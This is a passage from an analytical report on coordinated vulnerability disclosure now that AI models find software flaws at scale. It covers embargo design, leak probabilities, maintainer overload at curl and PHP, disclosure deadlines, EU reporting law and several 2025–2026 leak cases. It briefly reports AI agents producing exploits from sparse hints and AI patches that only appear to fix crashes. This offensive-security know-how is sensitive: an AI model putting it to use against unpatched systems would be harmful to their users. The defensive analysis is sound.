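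Encryption doesn't help machines that are offline when the vendor releases the key. It also delays a finished fix for people who could have used it, which is hard to justify when some attackers are already exploiting the flaw. In the example, each extra day of waiting would then lead to 1,000 more compromises. Brumley and colleagues left open what a vendor should do in that case, and they thought users might dislike having a patch they could not install.

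Administrators also cannot test the patch until the key arrives. If every machine installs it immediately, a faulty patch breaks all of them at once. If administrators test it first, attackers get time to study the unlocked patch. The vendor could let a few organisations test it in advance, but that brings back the risk of a leak.

Brumley and colleagues also considered disguising the patch with many meaningless changes, but a better comparison tool might find the fix anyway. Having users' machines pass the patch to one another was another option, but it might still be too slow. For open-source software, secrecy has to begin before the release. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011) found that developers often put security fixes in a public code repository before they shipped them to users, and that an attacker could pick out the fixes there. Removing the descriptions that gave the fixes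 away was not enough, because even an attacker who examined the changes in random order could lengthen the total period of vulnerability by a factor of four. The paper recommended developing fixes privately, and without that precaution an encrypted update would hide very little.

### Unequal targets and chosen victims

The example treats all systems as equally likely to suffer an attack, which makes early access look more effective than it is. The first organisations to receive a fix are often large and well defended. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* notes that hospitals, school districts and water utilities often lack the capacity to run the most capable AI security models themselves. Many of them would probably also struggle to use an embargoed patch.

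Suppose attackers compromise 0.05% a day of the 600,000 systems that get the patch early, and 0.175% a day of the other 400,000. The overall average is still 0.1%. Early patching then prevents about 8,700 compromises instead of 17,300, and the break-even chance of a 35-day leak falls from about one half to one quarter. If the early recipients would also have patched quickly after publication, halving their unpatched share every five days, early patching prevents about 2,200 compromises and the break-even chance falls to 6%. Giving the patch first to the 400,000 weaker systems would prevent about 20,200 compromises, if their owners could install it in time.

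A count of systems can also understate the value of early access. One server at a hosting company may hold thousands of customers' websites, so protecting it may prevent more harm than protecting thousands of home computers. Whoever draws up an embargo list should therefore estimate how much harm each recipient's early patching would prevent, rather than rely on the number of machines the recipient runs.

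Attacks are also uneven over time, so an average daily rate doesn't show the jump in danger when a mass campaign begins, as one did against PaperCut.

It also fits badly when attackers choose their victims. Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022), in *Software Updates Strategies*, collected reports of about 350 campaigns between 2008 and 2020 by 86 advanced persistent threats, skilled groups that pursue particular targets. They worked out which campaigns would have succeeded against organisations with different update schedules for five widely used Windows products, including Microsoft Office and Flash Player. Among the relevant campaigns, 22% would have succeeded against an organisation that installed every update immediately, 58% against one that waited a month and 72% against one that waited three months. Waiting one month multiplied the odds of compromise by 4.9, and waiting three months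 multiplied them by 9.1.

These figures apply to organisations already under attack, so they do not give the chance that an ordinary organisation will be compromised. They are also sensitive to timing, because Di Tizio and colleagues knew only the month of each event. When an update and an attack fell in the same month, the 22% figure assumes that the update came first. If the attack came first, immediate updating does no better than 58%, against 64% for waiting a month. The benefit of patching within days is quite uncertain in these data, though the added risk of waiting three months is clear. An organisation could also save effort by updating only to fix publicly known flaws. With the same one-month wait, it would have installed 44 updates instead of 357, at nearly the same risk.

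The example also follows a single flaw, while administrators deal with many at once. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models an organisation with limited capacity for repairs, where a surge of AI-found flaws creates a backlog and leaves each flaw open for longer. If a second flaw appears and the same staff must handle both, the unpatched share for each might halve every 40 days instead of every 20. Each flaw would then lead to about 57,700 compromises, and the two together would lead to four times as many as the original flaw alone. Connections between systems make this worse, since an attacker who takes over one machine can often use its access to reach others that are fully patched.

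## From an AI finding to a tested fix

AI helps with each step from checking a vulnerability report to testing the fix, but people still make most of the decisions. In open-source projects, many of these people are volunteers.

### Checking a report

A useful report on the image library would include a file that triggers the flaw. An engineer opens the file with a copy of the library built with sanitizers, which are extra checks that stop the program when it misuses memory. If the program stops where the report predicts, the bug is real. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a team that works this way. An OpenAI security model helps by tracing a submitted exploit through PHP's code to check whether the damage the reporter describes could happen. A person still tries to reproduce every report before the team gives a verdict. Ruling out a reported crash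 that never happens takes about as long as confirming a real one.

Large companies automate more of this work. According to Microsoft's *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026), the company has several models debate each suspected flaw in Windows. It then uses a second system to try to prove that the remaining flaws are real before engineers see them.

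The engineer also has to check for duplicates, because many people now run similar models on the same code. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* calls this the easiest check to automate, since even simple AI tools do well at comparing a new report with the open ones, especially if they look at which lines of code each report concerns. Duplicates can still get through. In November 2026, Anthropic lowered its count of reported flaws after discovering that many duplicated its own earlier findings (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

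Severity is harder to judge because it depends on facts outside the code. The image library's missing check is critical on a web server that opens strangers' pictures, but it hardly matters in a tool that opens only files its own developer made. Trail of Bits, a security firm, found that models without guidance tend to rate everything as critical. It helped most to give them the project's own written guidance on what it considers an attack and how it rates one. For one Python cryptography library, such documents sharply reduced false alarms.

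Some of the clearest evidence on severity comes from curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. In October 2026, curl joined OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that sends a model's findings to projects without human review. Anthropic started the service because its reviewers could not keep up. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that people had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 suspected flaws.

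*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports the curl project's verdicts on 45 supposed vulnerabilities that the scanner sent it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, and the other maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs, and the remaining one described the problem backwards. The scanner had therefore found something wrong in 41 of the 45 cases (91%), but only 11% were vulnerabilities. Stenberg considered the reports high in quality but thought the scanner classified bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily.

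An earlier test went much better. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that professional testers checked 97 findings that an early version of the scanner had produced across 48 projects. Eighty-five met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. The two results are compatible because the testers looked only at findings of high or critical severity, while the scanner had rated 44 of curl's 45 findings low. Curl's code has also had unusually thorough audits, so fewer serious flaws are left to find. In addition, its maintainers had recently raised their threshold for calling something a vulnerability.

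### Anthropic's funnel

The number of flaws falls steeply at each step. In May 2026, Anthropic published figures for more than 1,000 open-source projects it had scanned with Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model at the centre of Project Glasswing.

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Suspected flaws that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
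| Of those, flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Flaws that the checkers also rated high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| High or critical flaws that maintainers had received | about 530 |
| High or critical flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

Outside security firms did most of the checking. Some of the 530 reports were not among the 1,094 confirmed flaws, because some maintainers had asked for findings without waiting for a check. These unchecked reports included 175 that only the model had rated high or critical. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws, so part of the queue had formed before the maintainers were involved.

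Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still well within the 90 days that maintainers normally get. Some maintainers patch without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic was probably missing some fixes. Its reports were also adding to the work of people who were already overloaded.

Later figures let us test the first reason. The table compares the May totals for all severities, which Coopersmith (2026) posted to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, with the totals Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November.

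| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reported flaws | 6% | 12% |

The patched share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. The 90-day period no longer explains much of this backlog. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws that maintainers knew about by May, roughly 60% of those early reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because some of the reports will have been duplicates and Anthropic still misses quiet fixes. Overload seems to explain a large part of the backlog.

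VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. It compares the 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings with all 37,966 suspected flaws, and counts only 15 new fixes since September. But Anthropic had not sent maintainers roughly 33,000 of those flaws, so they could hardly fix them, and Anthropic's overall count of patches was 629. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, also finds that only part of the criticism holds. It notes that the ledger omits fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own software.

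VulnCheck also misread about 1,650 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. In the ledger, "duplicate" means that Anthropic had recorded the same flaw twice. VulnCheck's criticism of the true-positive rate is stronger. Anthropic counts 94.2% of checked findings as true positives, but that figure includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, so it is a poor guide to how many useful patches will follow. Anthropic itself considers the number of patches a more reliable measure.

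### Why some maintainers want fewer reports

In May, some maintainers told Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Flaws that Mythos Preview found and rated high or critical took an average of two weeks to patch.

At curl, assessing reports takes up most of the time. In September 2025, Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, counted three or four security reports a week, handled by a team of seven. By late October 2026, about ten were arriving each day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Someone has to spend hours or days working out whether each one describes a vulnerability. The end of AI-generated nonsense has not made the job easier. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, notes that better reports take longer to assess, since nobody can dismiss them at a glance, and that the fix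 is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem.

PHP's team is in a similar position. Between 1 July and 14 October 2026, it published 15 CVEs and closed 106 other reports that were duplicates, could not be reproduced or did not describe vulnerabilities, but it still had a backlog.

In response, curl has since 26 October asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the change as a survival strategy for maintainers close to their limit. Attackers can read these reports before a patch exists, but the maintainers still handle high and critical flaws privately, which make up less than a tenth of submissions.

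Finders can also control how quickly they report vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the company agrees on a sustainable rate with maintainers before sending one project a large number of findings. It also considers severity and the maintainers' existing load. This is a kind of staged disclosure, in which the maintainers themselves learn about flaws in batches.

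Deadlines make the size of a batch important. Suppose maintainers can fix five flaws a week and receive 60 at once. They can fix all 60 within 90 days. In 30 days, the limit Anthropic will set for serious flaws from January 2027, they can fix only about 21, so about 39 flaws could become public without a patch. If the finder sends 20 a month instead, starting with the worst, the maintainers can finish each batch in time. But the maintainers then don't learn about the last 20 flaws for two months, and someone else may find them first. Anthropic has seen such rediscovery become more common and gives it as a reason for the shorter deadlines.

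A finder could avoid this problem by sending all its findings at once without a deadline, so that maintainers could choose their own order and fix related flaws together. OSS Scanner comes close to this, since its unchecked findings have no fixed publication date. But Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with confirmed serious reports, and many projects do not.

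### Writing the fix and testing it

Even a short patch to the image library can go wrong. Suppose the maintainers add a check that rejects any picture more than 10,000 pixels wide. An attacker might get around it with a picture 9,000 pixels wide but tall enough to still take up too much memory. The programmer may have made the same mistake in the code for another image format, which the patch does not touch. The hospital may also have legitimate scans that are 12,000 pixels wide, which the new version will refuse to open. A careful maintainer therefore reruns the original malformed file and also tests for bypasses, related flaws and regressions.

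Microsoft's engineers use AI to propose fixes that fit the surrounding code, look for related flaws elsewhere, and choose the regression tests that a change is most likely to affect. People still review the code. Trail of Bits built a system that works out the pattern behind each past CVE and searches other code for the same mistake. According to OpenAI, other agents then remove duplicates and likely false alarms before an engineer confirms the remaining findings.

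In August 2025, the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested automatic patching on a large scale. Systems working without human help searched open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. They found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied patches for 11. A patch had to stop known attacks and leave the program working, so these results are better evidence than a count of plausible-looking patches. A patch could still pass both tests and miss a bypass that the organisers had not thought of.

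In October 2025, Google DeepMind presented CodeMender, an agent that had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. The agent tests its own patches, and a second model compares the old and new code for unintended changes. Researchers also reviewed every patch before submitting it, so the 72 fixes do not show how often the agent is right by itself.

Meta's 2025 benchmark AutoPatchBench tested for patches that only appear to work. It first checked whether a patched program still crashed on the original input. It then tried many new inputs and compared the program's behaviour with that of a human-fixed version. Models of the time stopped the original crash in more than half the cases, but only a small minority of their patches passed the further checks. For instance, a patch can prevent a crash by making the program stop processing the input early, without fixing the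 underlying mistake.

Current models would very likely do better. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding flaws, language models' success rate rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. But repairing a flaw is a different skill from finding one, and curl's experience suggests that repair still needs close attention. Some patches that came with the OSS Scanner reports were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. One patch would have replaced correct code with code that contained the flaw the report warned about. Two weeks after the reports arrived, 11 of the 41 real problems still had no fix.

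Patches from other contributors add to the work. Stenberg saw a steep rise in AI-assisted changes to curl in autumn 2026 and suspected that some contributors did not understand what their agents had written. The project now limits each person to two open proposals.

A bad security patch can be worse than other bad changes. If it leaves a bypass, administrators believe they are safe while attackers can see from the patch which code to study.

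### Companies and volunteers

Companies that repair their own code move much faster than volunteers who maintain open-source projects. Claude Security, an Anthropic product, scans a customer's code and drafts a patch for each confirmed flaw, which the customer must approve before anything changes. Customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. By about the same time, maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it fixed more than 18,000 issues in its own systems, compared with 629 patches in open source.

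These totals measure different kinds of work. A company's "security issue" may be a minor setting that one employee can fix in minutes, while a flaw in a popular library may affect thousands of programs that depend on the library's exact behaviour. Anthropic also did not say how many companies account for the 2,100 patches. Still, there are good reasons to expect a large difference, because a company can assign paid staff, decide how serious a flaw is, and release the fix without negotiating with an outside finder.

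OpenAI and Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet in June 2026 to give volunteers some of the same help. Engineers first ask a project's maintainers what they need. The engineers then search the code with OpenAI's models, reproduce each finding, remove duplicates, correct severity ratings, and write patches and tests in the form the maintainers prefer. The maintainers decide what to accept and how to disclose it.

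In the first week, Trail of Bits worked on 19 projects, including curl and Python, and found hundreds of bugs. Its engineers publicly proposed 64 changes and filed 51 issues. Maintainers had accepted 37 of the changes and had fixed and closed 19 of the issues. The engineers reported other bugs privately, and maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web traffic, wrote and accepted fixes for eight of them within hours. Volunteers can evidently work very quickly when the reports are clear and few.

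The 37 accepted changes include tests, security tools and ordinary features as well as vulnerability fixes. The first week depended on dozens of specialists who had cleared their schedules. Trail of Bits estimated that a model took less than a day to build a testing system that would have taken an expert two to three weeks, but engineers still checked every security finding by hand. The programme had just over 30 projects at that stage, while Anthropic had reported flaws to 680 projects by November, so extending this kind of help to all of them would take many more engineers.

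The security company Aisle has worked with curl in a similar way for about a year. Its engineers found flaws that led to 35 CVEs, more than any other group or person has found in curl, and contributed several dozen changes to the code. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, has only praise for the arrangement and credits the skilled people behind the AI tools. Stenberg, who maintains curl, was considering leaving OSS Scanner if its findings stayed so trivial. Both programs sent curl many AI findings, but Aisle's people did much of the checking and some of the repair.

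### Larger releases

Where maintainers and companies do keep up, their releases contain many more fixes. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times the usual number of patches. Microsoft told Windows customers in July 2026 to expect more fixes in each security release.

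Maintainers who support old versions have to repeat some of the work. When curl published 24 vulnerabilities with one release in October, it also updated three older versions, which took 55 separate patches, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*. The team did this in a six-week cycle instead of the usual eight.

The number of updates grows more slowly than the number of fixes, since a person who installs Firefox 150 gets all 271 fixes at once. But each fix is another change that could break something. If each of the 271 fixes independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a regression, the chance of at least one regression in the release would be about 24%. With 25 fixes, it would be about 2.5%. An administrator who delays the larger release because of that risk also delays all the fixes that work.

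## Giving some organisations the fix before the public

An administrator who first hears of a large security release on publication day has to test it while attackers are studying it. Maintainers can give some administrators more time by telling them beforehand under an embargo, which requires them to keep the release secret until an agreed date. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, argues that without an embargo, attackers could use a severe flaw before customers had a patch to install. Someone has to choose the recipients, set the end date and decide what to do if the secret gets out.

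### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI drew up its plan of October 2026 after a two-month response to flaws in PHP. Applied to the image library, the process that Zorz describes would run like this:

1. The maintainers, the researcher and technical partners confirm the flaw, judge its impact, and write and test a patch. They also have the most capable AI models look for ways around the patch and for related flaws.
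2. Organisations that need time to prepare get a head start. The Linux distributor adapts the patch for older releases, the hosting company tests a way to block malformed files, and a security vendor writes firewall rules.
3. The group brings in governments. In the PHP case, these included the US agency CISA, two White House bodies and international partners.
4. Once the patch and the publication plan are firm, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
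5. The maintainers release the patch. The group publishes guidance and keeps helping while operators install it.

The group that receives the patch stays small while the patch may still change, so fewer people have to redo their work if it does. Governments learn of the flaw before most operators, so an agency like CISA can prepare warnings and check government systems. But some governments' intelligence services collect flaws for their own operations, and early notice gives them a flaw that almost nobody has patched.

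OpenAI wants comparable organisations to be judged by the same three criteria for early notice: their role in protecting others, how much time they need and their ability to handle sensitive information. The hosting company does well on all three. The hospital needs more time than anyone else in the example, but it protects few other organisations' machines and may have no security team to keep the information secret. The plan doesn't set out how to weigh the criteria in such cases and leaves the final decision to the maintainers. Volunteer maintainers who know their code well may still know little about which hosting companies or hospitals can be trusted.

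Even when recipients get only the information their work requires, a good deal of dangerous detail still spreads. A vendor testing a firewall rule may need a working exploit, and a distributor needs the patch, which reveals nearly as much about the vulnerability.

The group would reconsider the schedule if attackers start using the flaw, if details leak, if a public patch reveals it, or if work on the fix stalls and the delay itself puts users at risk. None of these events automatically leads to publication. If details leak a day before the patch is ready, waiting may be sensible, but if the patch is a month away, administrators probably need to know at least how to switch off the affected feature.

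### How long the secret lasts

Finders set deadlines partly because a vendor under no pressure may leave a flaw unfixed. Under a common convention, set by Google's Project Zero team in 2021, the vendor gets 90 days to release a patch, and the finder publishes full technical details 30 days after the release. Anthropic has put the usual wait after a patch at about 45 days. Deadlines can also make a flaw public before its patch is ready. Tech Brew describes a 2015 dispute between Google and Microsoft, in which Google published a Windows flaw because its 90 days had run out, two days before Microsoft's patch was due. Google soon added a 14-day grace period for vendors that had a patch on the way.

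Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets much shorter deadlines for flaws that the company reports from 1 January 2027. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws OpenAI finds in other people's software, sets no fixed dates.

| | Anthropic, from January 2027 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline without a patch | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 days for the rest | None |
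| Extension | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress | Not needed |
| Flaw already under attack | 7 days, with 7 more on request | May publish on credible evidence |
| Maintainer does not respond | Goes to an outside coordinator after 15 days, publishes at the deadline | May publish |
| Full details after a patch | Usually 30 days later | No set wait |

Under Anthropic's policy, the maintainers of the image library would know on the day of the report that they had 30 days, or 44 with the extension. A distributor could plan around those dates too. Under OpenAI's policy, publication usually waits for the maintainers' consent, which suits overloaded volunteers but makes planning harder for everyone else. OpenAI also reserves the right to inform official bodies such as CISA without that consent.

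The shorter deadline would not leave enough time for a response like the one to PHP. Two months is longer than 44 days, so Anthropic would have needed an exception to keep such a flaw secret for that long. The policy allows exceptions for problems that affect many projects at once and for unusually complex repairs. These exceptions will probably be common for the most important flaws, since flaws in widely used software also take many parties to fix.

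Severity may also become negotiable. Anthropic usually accepts the maintainer's rating when the two disagree, so a maintainer who rates a flaw medium instead of high gains 15 days. Attackers who already know about the flaw gain those days too.

A deadline puts pressure on vendors only if they expect the finder to keep to it. By about June 2026, VulnCheck had counted ten of Anthropic's findings that were past the old 90-day limit and still unpublished, with 168 more due in the next month. If those flaws had no patch, publishing them on time would have helped attackers most. But maintainers who see deadlines pass without publication have less reason to hurry. Anthropic has responded with shorter deadlines and fewer reports at once. These measures work only together, because a volunteer with 60 open reports can't work three times faster to meet a shorter deadline.

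VulnCheck also objected that the earlier policy seemed to contradict itself about what happens once a patch is out. The new wording has a similar tension, because Anthropic aims to share details with defenders when a patch appears but also to withhold full technical details for 30 days. These aims are compatible if defenders first get enough detail to recognise an attack and get the full explanation later.

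### When European law requires a report

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets reporting deadlines that an embargo agreement cannot extend. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU have had to report any flaw in their products once they learn that attackers are actively exploiting it. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The reports go through a shared platform to a national incident-response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

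The duty begins only with reliable evidence of an attack. Neither discovering a flaw nor running a working exploit on the researcher's own computer triggers it, so an AI-found flaw can stay under embargo as long as nobody is known to have used it in an attack. Suppose the Linux distributor has known about the image flaw for two weeks when it finds that intruders have used it against a customer. It then has one day to send the warning, even if it promised the maintainers another week of silence. Maintainers would do well to write this exception into the embargo terms so that the report doesn't surprise them.

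These rules do not cover volunteers who publish a library without a commercial purpose, or medical devices such as the hospital's scanners, which have separate rules. They do cover the company that sells the photo app, although it may not know about the embargo.

In October 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the act, dozens of security specialists warned in an open letter that it would give many government agencies a running list of unpatched flaws, which thieves might steal and intelligence services might use. The final text partly addresses this concern. The early warning does not have to include an exploit, and the 72-hour notification only has to describe the general nature of the flaw and the attack. The national team that receives a report normally passes it to its counterparts in other affected countries, but it can delay this on security grounds, including while a coordinated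 disclosure is under way.

The risk is also smaller than for a flaw unknown to attackers, because some attackers already have this one and the manufacturer must in any case tell affected customers about it and any measures they can take. A leak from the reporting system could still turn a few targeted break-ins into a mass campaign. On balance, the act probably does little harm to embargoes that are working, and it makes failed ones harder to prolong.

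### The chance of a leak

Secrecy becomes fragile surprisingly quickly as the circle grows. If each of 100 parties has a 0.5% chance of leaking a flaw, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{100} \approx 39\%$$

The chance of a leak is about 10% with 20 parties and about 78% with 300. The chance that any one party leaks is an assumption, since nobody publishes a reliable rate and many leaks go unnoticed.

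Telling most parties late makes a leak much less likely. Suppose each party's 0.5% chance of leaking is spread evenly over a 35-day embargo. If 20 parties know from the start and the other 80 join for the last seven days, the chance of a leak falls from 39% to about 17%. If one of the latecomers does leak, attackers have at most a week before publication. This is a good argument for keeping OpenAI's second and fourth stages apart.

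A "party" may also contain many people. If each informed person has a 0.1% chance of leaking the secret and 100 organisations each tell five employees, the chance of a leak is the same 39%. If each organisation tells 25 employees, the chance is about 92%. Red Hat's embargo policy therefore limits information to people who need it, and Red Hat will not share it with a partner without permission from whoever supplied it.

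The calculation's least reliable assumption is that every party is equally likely to leak. If 99 parties each have a 0.1% chance of leaking and one has a 40% chance, the average is still about 0.5%, and the chance of at least one leak is about 46%. Removing the riskiest party reduces that chance to about 9%, while removing any other barely changes it. A maintainer who could identify the riskiest recipient would gain more by removing it than by cutting the list in half at random, but reliable evidence about recipients is hard to get, as Microsoft found in 2025.

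### The SharePoint inquiry

The Microsoft Active Protections Program gives security vendors details of flaws shortly before Microsoft patches them, so that the vendors can have protections ready. At a hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025, a researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within organisations. Microsoft released patches on 8 July, the day after attackers began trying to exploit the flaws.

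They later found ways around the patches, and Microsoft had to issue emergency updates. Attackers broke into hundreds of organisations, including the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Microsoft attributed some of the attacks to groups linked to the Chinese state.

Bloomberg reported in late July that Microsoft was investigating whether the partner programme had leaked the flaws. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which ran the contest, said that partners had received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and thought the flaws had most likely leaked from the programme. Chinese companies belonged to the programme, and since 2021 Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report flaws to the government within 48 hours. Unlike the European duty, this requirement applies even if no one has exploited the flaw.

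The public evidence does not settle the question. It was publicly known in May, from news of the Berlin demonstration, that SharePoint contained a serious flaw, and a skilled group could have spent seven weeks looking for it. Someone could also have stolen the details from Microsoft, the contest organisers or a partner. Microsoft declined to discuss the state of its investigation when it confirmed changes to the programme in August.

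Under the new rules, Microsoft no longer gives exploit code in advance to companies in countries that make them report flaws to the government. These companies get a general written description when Microsoft releases the patch. Microsoft based the restriction on recipients' legal obligations instead of trying to prove who had leaked. The rule is simple to apply and may remove a large risk, but customers who rely on those companies get protection later. It also does not address leaks from partners in other countries.

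### Rediscovery and the Linux flaws of 2026

Even if nobody leaks a flaw, secrecy fails if someone else finds it independently. Such rediscovery seems to have been fairly rare before capable AI. In a 2017 RAND Corporation study of a private stockpile of zero-day exploits, Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the flaws within a year. At a constant rate, that is about 1.4% in 90 days.

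Several cases from 2026 look very different. Ten people found the same payment flaw in one company's website within about six weeks. The security firm Wiz independently found both PHP flaws. Such coincidences attract attention because they are striking, so they can't give an overall rate. If a flaw in some heavily searched program had a 1% chance of being rediscovered each day, the total chance would be about 7% after a week, 26% after 30 days and 60% after 90 days. A finder with that estimate would have good reason to prefer Anthropic's new deadline to the old one.

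Many people who rediscover a flaw report it and do no harm. Their reports are still a useful warning, because attackers can run similar models on the same code. Zorz's list of reasons to revisit OpenAI's schedule does not include a second independent report, and it probably should.

Linux had two failures of secrecy in quick succession in spring 2026. In one, researchers published Copy Fail, a kernel flaw that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine, before the main distributors had packages with the fix. Most users get the kernel, the core of the operating system, from a distributor such as Red Hat, so a fix in the kernel developers' own code protects few machines until distributors release packages. One critic on the forum Hacker News argued that basic care meant making sure patches had reached users before ending the embargo.

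Hyunwoo Kim, a security researcher, quickly saw that the fixes for Copy Fail were not enough, and sent the kernel developers a patch for a related problem that became known as Dirty Frag. Kim followed the common Linux practice of repairing the code openly without mentioning security and explaining the danger only to a closed list of security engineers. Nine hours after Kim's report, Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported one of the same flaws. Someone else then noticed the public code change, understood what it meant and announced it. The participants considered the embargo over, and the full details came out. Until patched packages arrived, administrators could switch off the affected parts of the kernel, but some virtual private networks depend on them.

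These failures had different causes. With Copy Fail, the finders and the distributors did not coordinate the publication date. With Dirty Frag, the patch was public during the embargo, so anyone who read it carefully could discover the vulnerability without a leak. Fixing vulnerabilities quietly in public used to work reasonably well because a security fix was hard to spot among thousands of ordinary changes. AI makes it easy to examine every change, and as the number of security fixes grows, there are more for a search to find.

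### The argument over open-source embargoes

In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) concluded from a similar experience that embargoes no longer give open-source projects much extra time. Madhavapeddy helps maintain cohttp, a web server library written in the programming language OCaml. In August 2026, someone privately reported a flaw that could let outsiders reach files they should not see. Before studying the report in detail, Madhavapeddy asked an AI agent to investigate that general type of problem. A Claude model refused, but the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related issues, and the agent produced an exploit against a local test server in under a minute.

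Madhavapeddy then posted a proposed fix publicly for more people to review. Within about ten minutes, the server behind Madhavapeddy's website was receiving requests that tried the same kind of attack. If a rough idea of the flaw is enough for an agent, an odd question on a mailing list or a stray code change can undo an embargo, even when nobody reveals the details.

The server logs are weaker evidence than the experiment with the agent. Automated scanners constantly try this kind of attack on websites, so some of the requests might have arrived anyway, although their close match with the flaw makes a connection plausible. The fix was also public by then, so what followed is better evidence of the risk of reviewing security fixes in the open than of whether a private fix would have stayed private.

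Madhavapeddy also cites an experiment by Fang and colleagues, who gave an agent based on GPT-4 a set of 15 known vulnerabilities. It exploited 13 of them (87%) when it had their CVE descriptions and one (7%) when it did not. A CVE description usually identifies the faulty component and what an attacker can do, so it reveals much more than a rumour. If anything, the gap is evidence that secrecy protected users from agents of that generation. Current models are far better at finding flaws without a description, so secrecy now protects users less. But the main danger is then that someone else finds the flaw independently, and a rumour adds less to that danger.

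The quick attacks in Madhavapeddy's account can support the opposite conclusion. Attackers tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a programming tool, nine hours after its advisory appeared, and a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, after 20 hours. Few administrators can test and install a patch in nine hours. A hosting company that had been told about the flaw a few days earlier could have set up a way to block the attack before the advisory came out.

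Defenders of embargoes mostly want to keep them short and hide more of the work. The private mailing list through which Linux distributors share flaws has long capped its embargoes at 14 days. Writing for Red Hat in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Fox (2026) argues that the speed of AI cannot replace a process that depends on people and trust. Red Hat's policy usually keeps even the existence of a flaw secret, which is the right precaution if a rumour is enough to start people searching for the flaw.

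Distributors also use private builds to turn the privately written patch into tested packages before publication, so that the source code, packages and advisory appear together. If cohttp's maintainers had worked this way, the public would have seen the fix and the new release at the same time, with no review period in between for attackers to exploit.

A fix shared privately first gets less scrutiny than one developed in the open. Madhavapeddy posted the fix publicly so that more people would look at it, and a small private group is more likely to miss a bypass or a regression. If the maintainers have access to capable AI models, they can use them for some of the missing review, as in OpenAI's first stage.

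Even a good private build helps only the people who install it. Google can send small updates directly to copies of Chrome, but Madhavapeddy points out that OCaml's developers have no such control over the machines that run their software. For a library, the wait for other developers to rebuild their products begins when the fix is published, even if the maintainers kept it secret until then.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than Madhavapeddy's. A long embargo on a flaw in popular code is now unlikely to work, and an embargo does little once the patch is public. But a week or two of private work still seems worthwhile when a few recipients can use it to protect many systems.

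### Who hears last

Early notice tends to go to large companies, partly because one hosting company can protect thousands of small websites without telling their owners about the flaw. Telling each owner separately would require thousands of private messages, and by the arithmetic above, the flaw would almost certainly leak. Large companies also have staff who can test an unfinished patch and keep quiet about it.

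This justification is weaker when the recipient mainly protects itself. A large bank that runs the image library on its own servers has no more right to a secure system than the hospital does. If the bank patches during the embargo and the hospital cannot, the hospital becomes a more attractive target on publication day. The third criterion, the ability to handle sensitive information, widens the gap because it favours organisations that already have good security teams. Early notice can also give a hosting company a commercial advantage, since it can always be ready on publication day when a smaller competitor is not.

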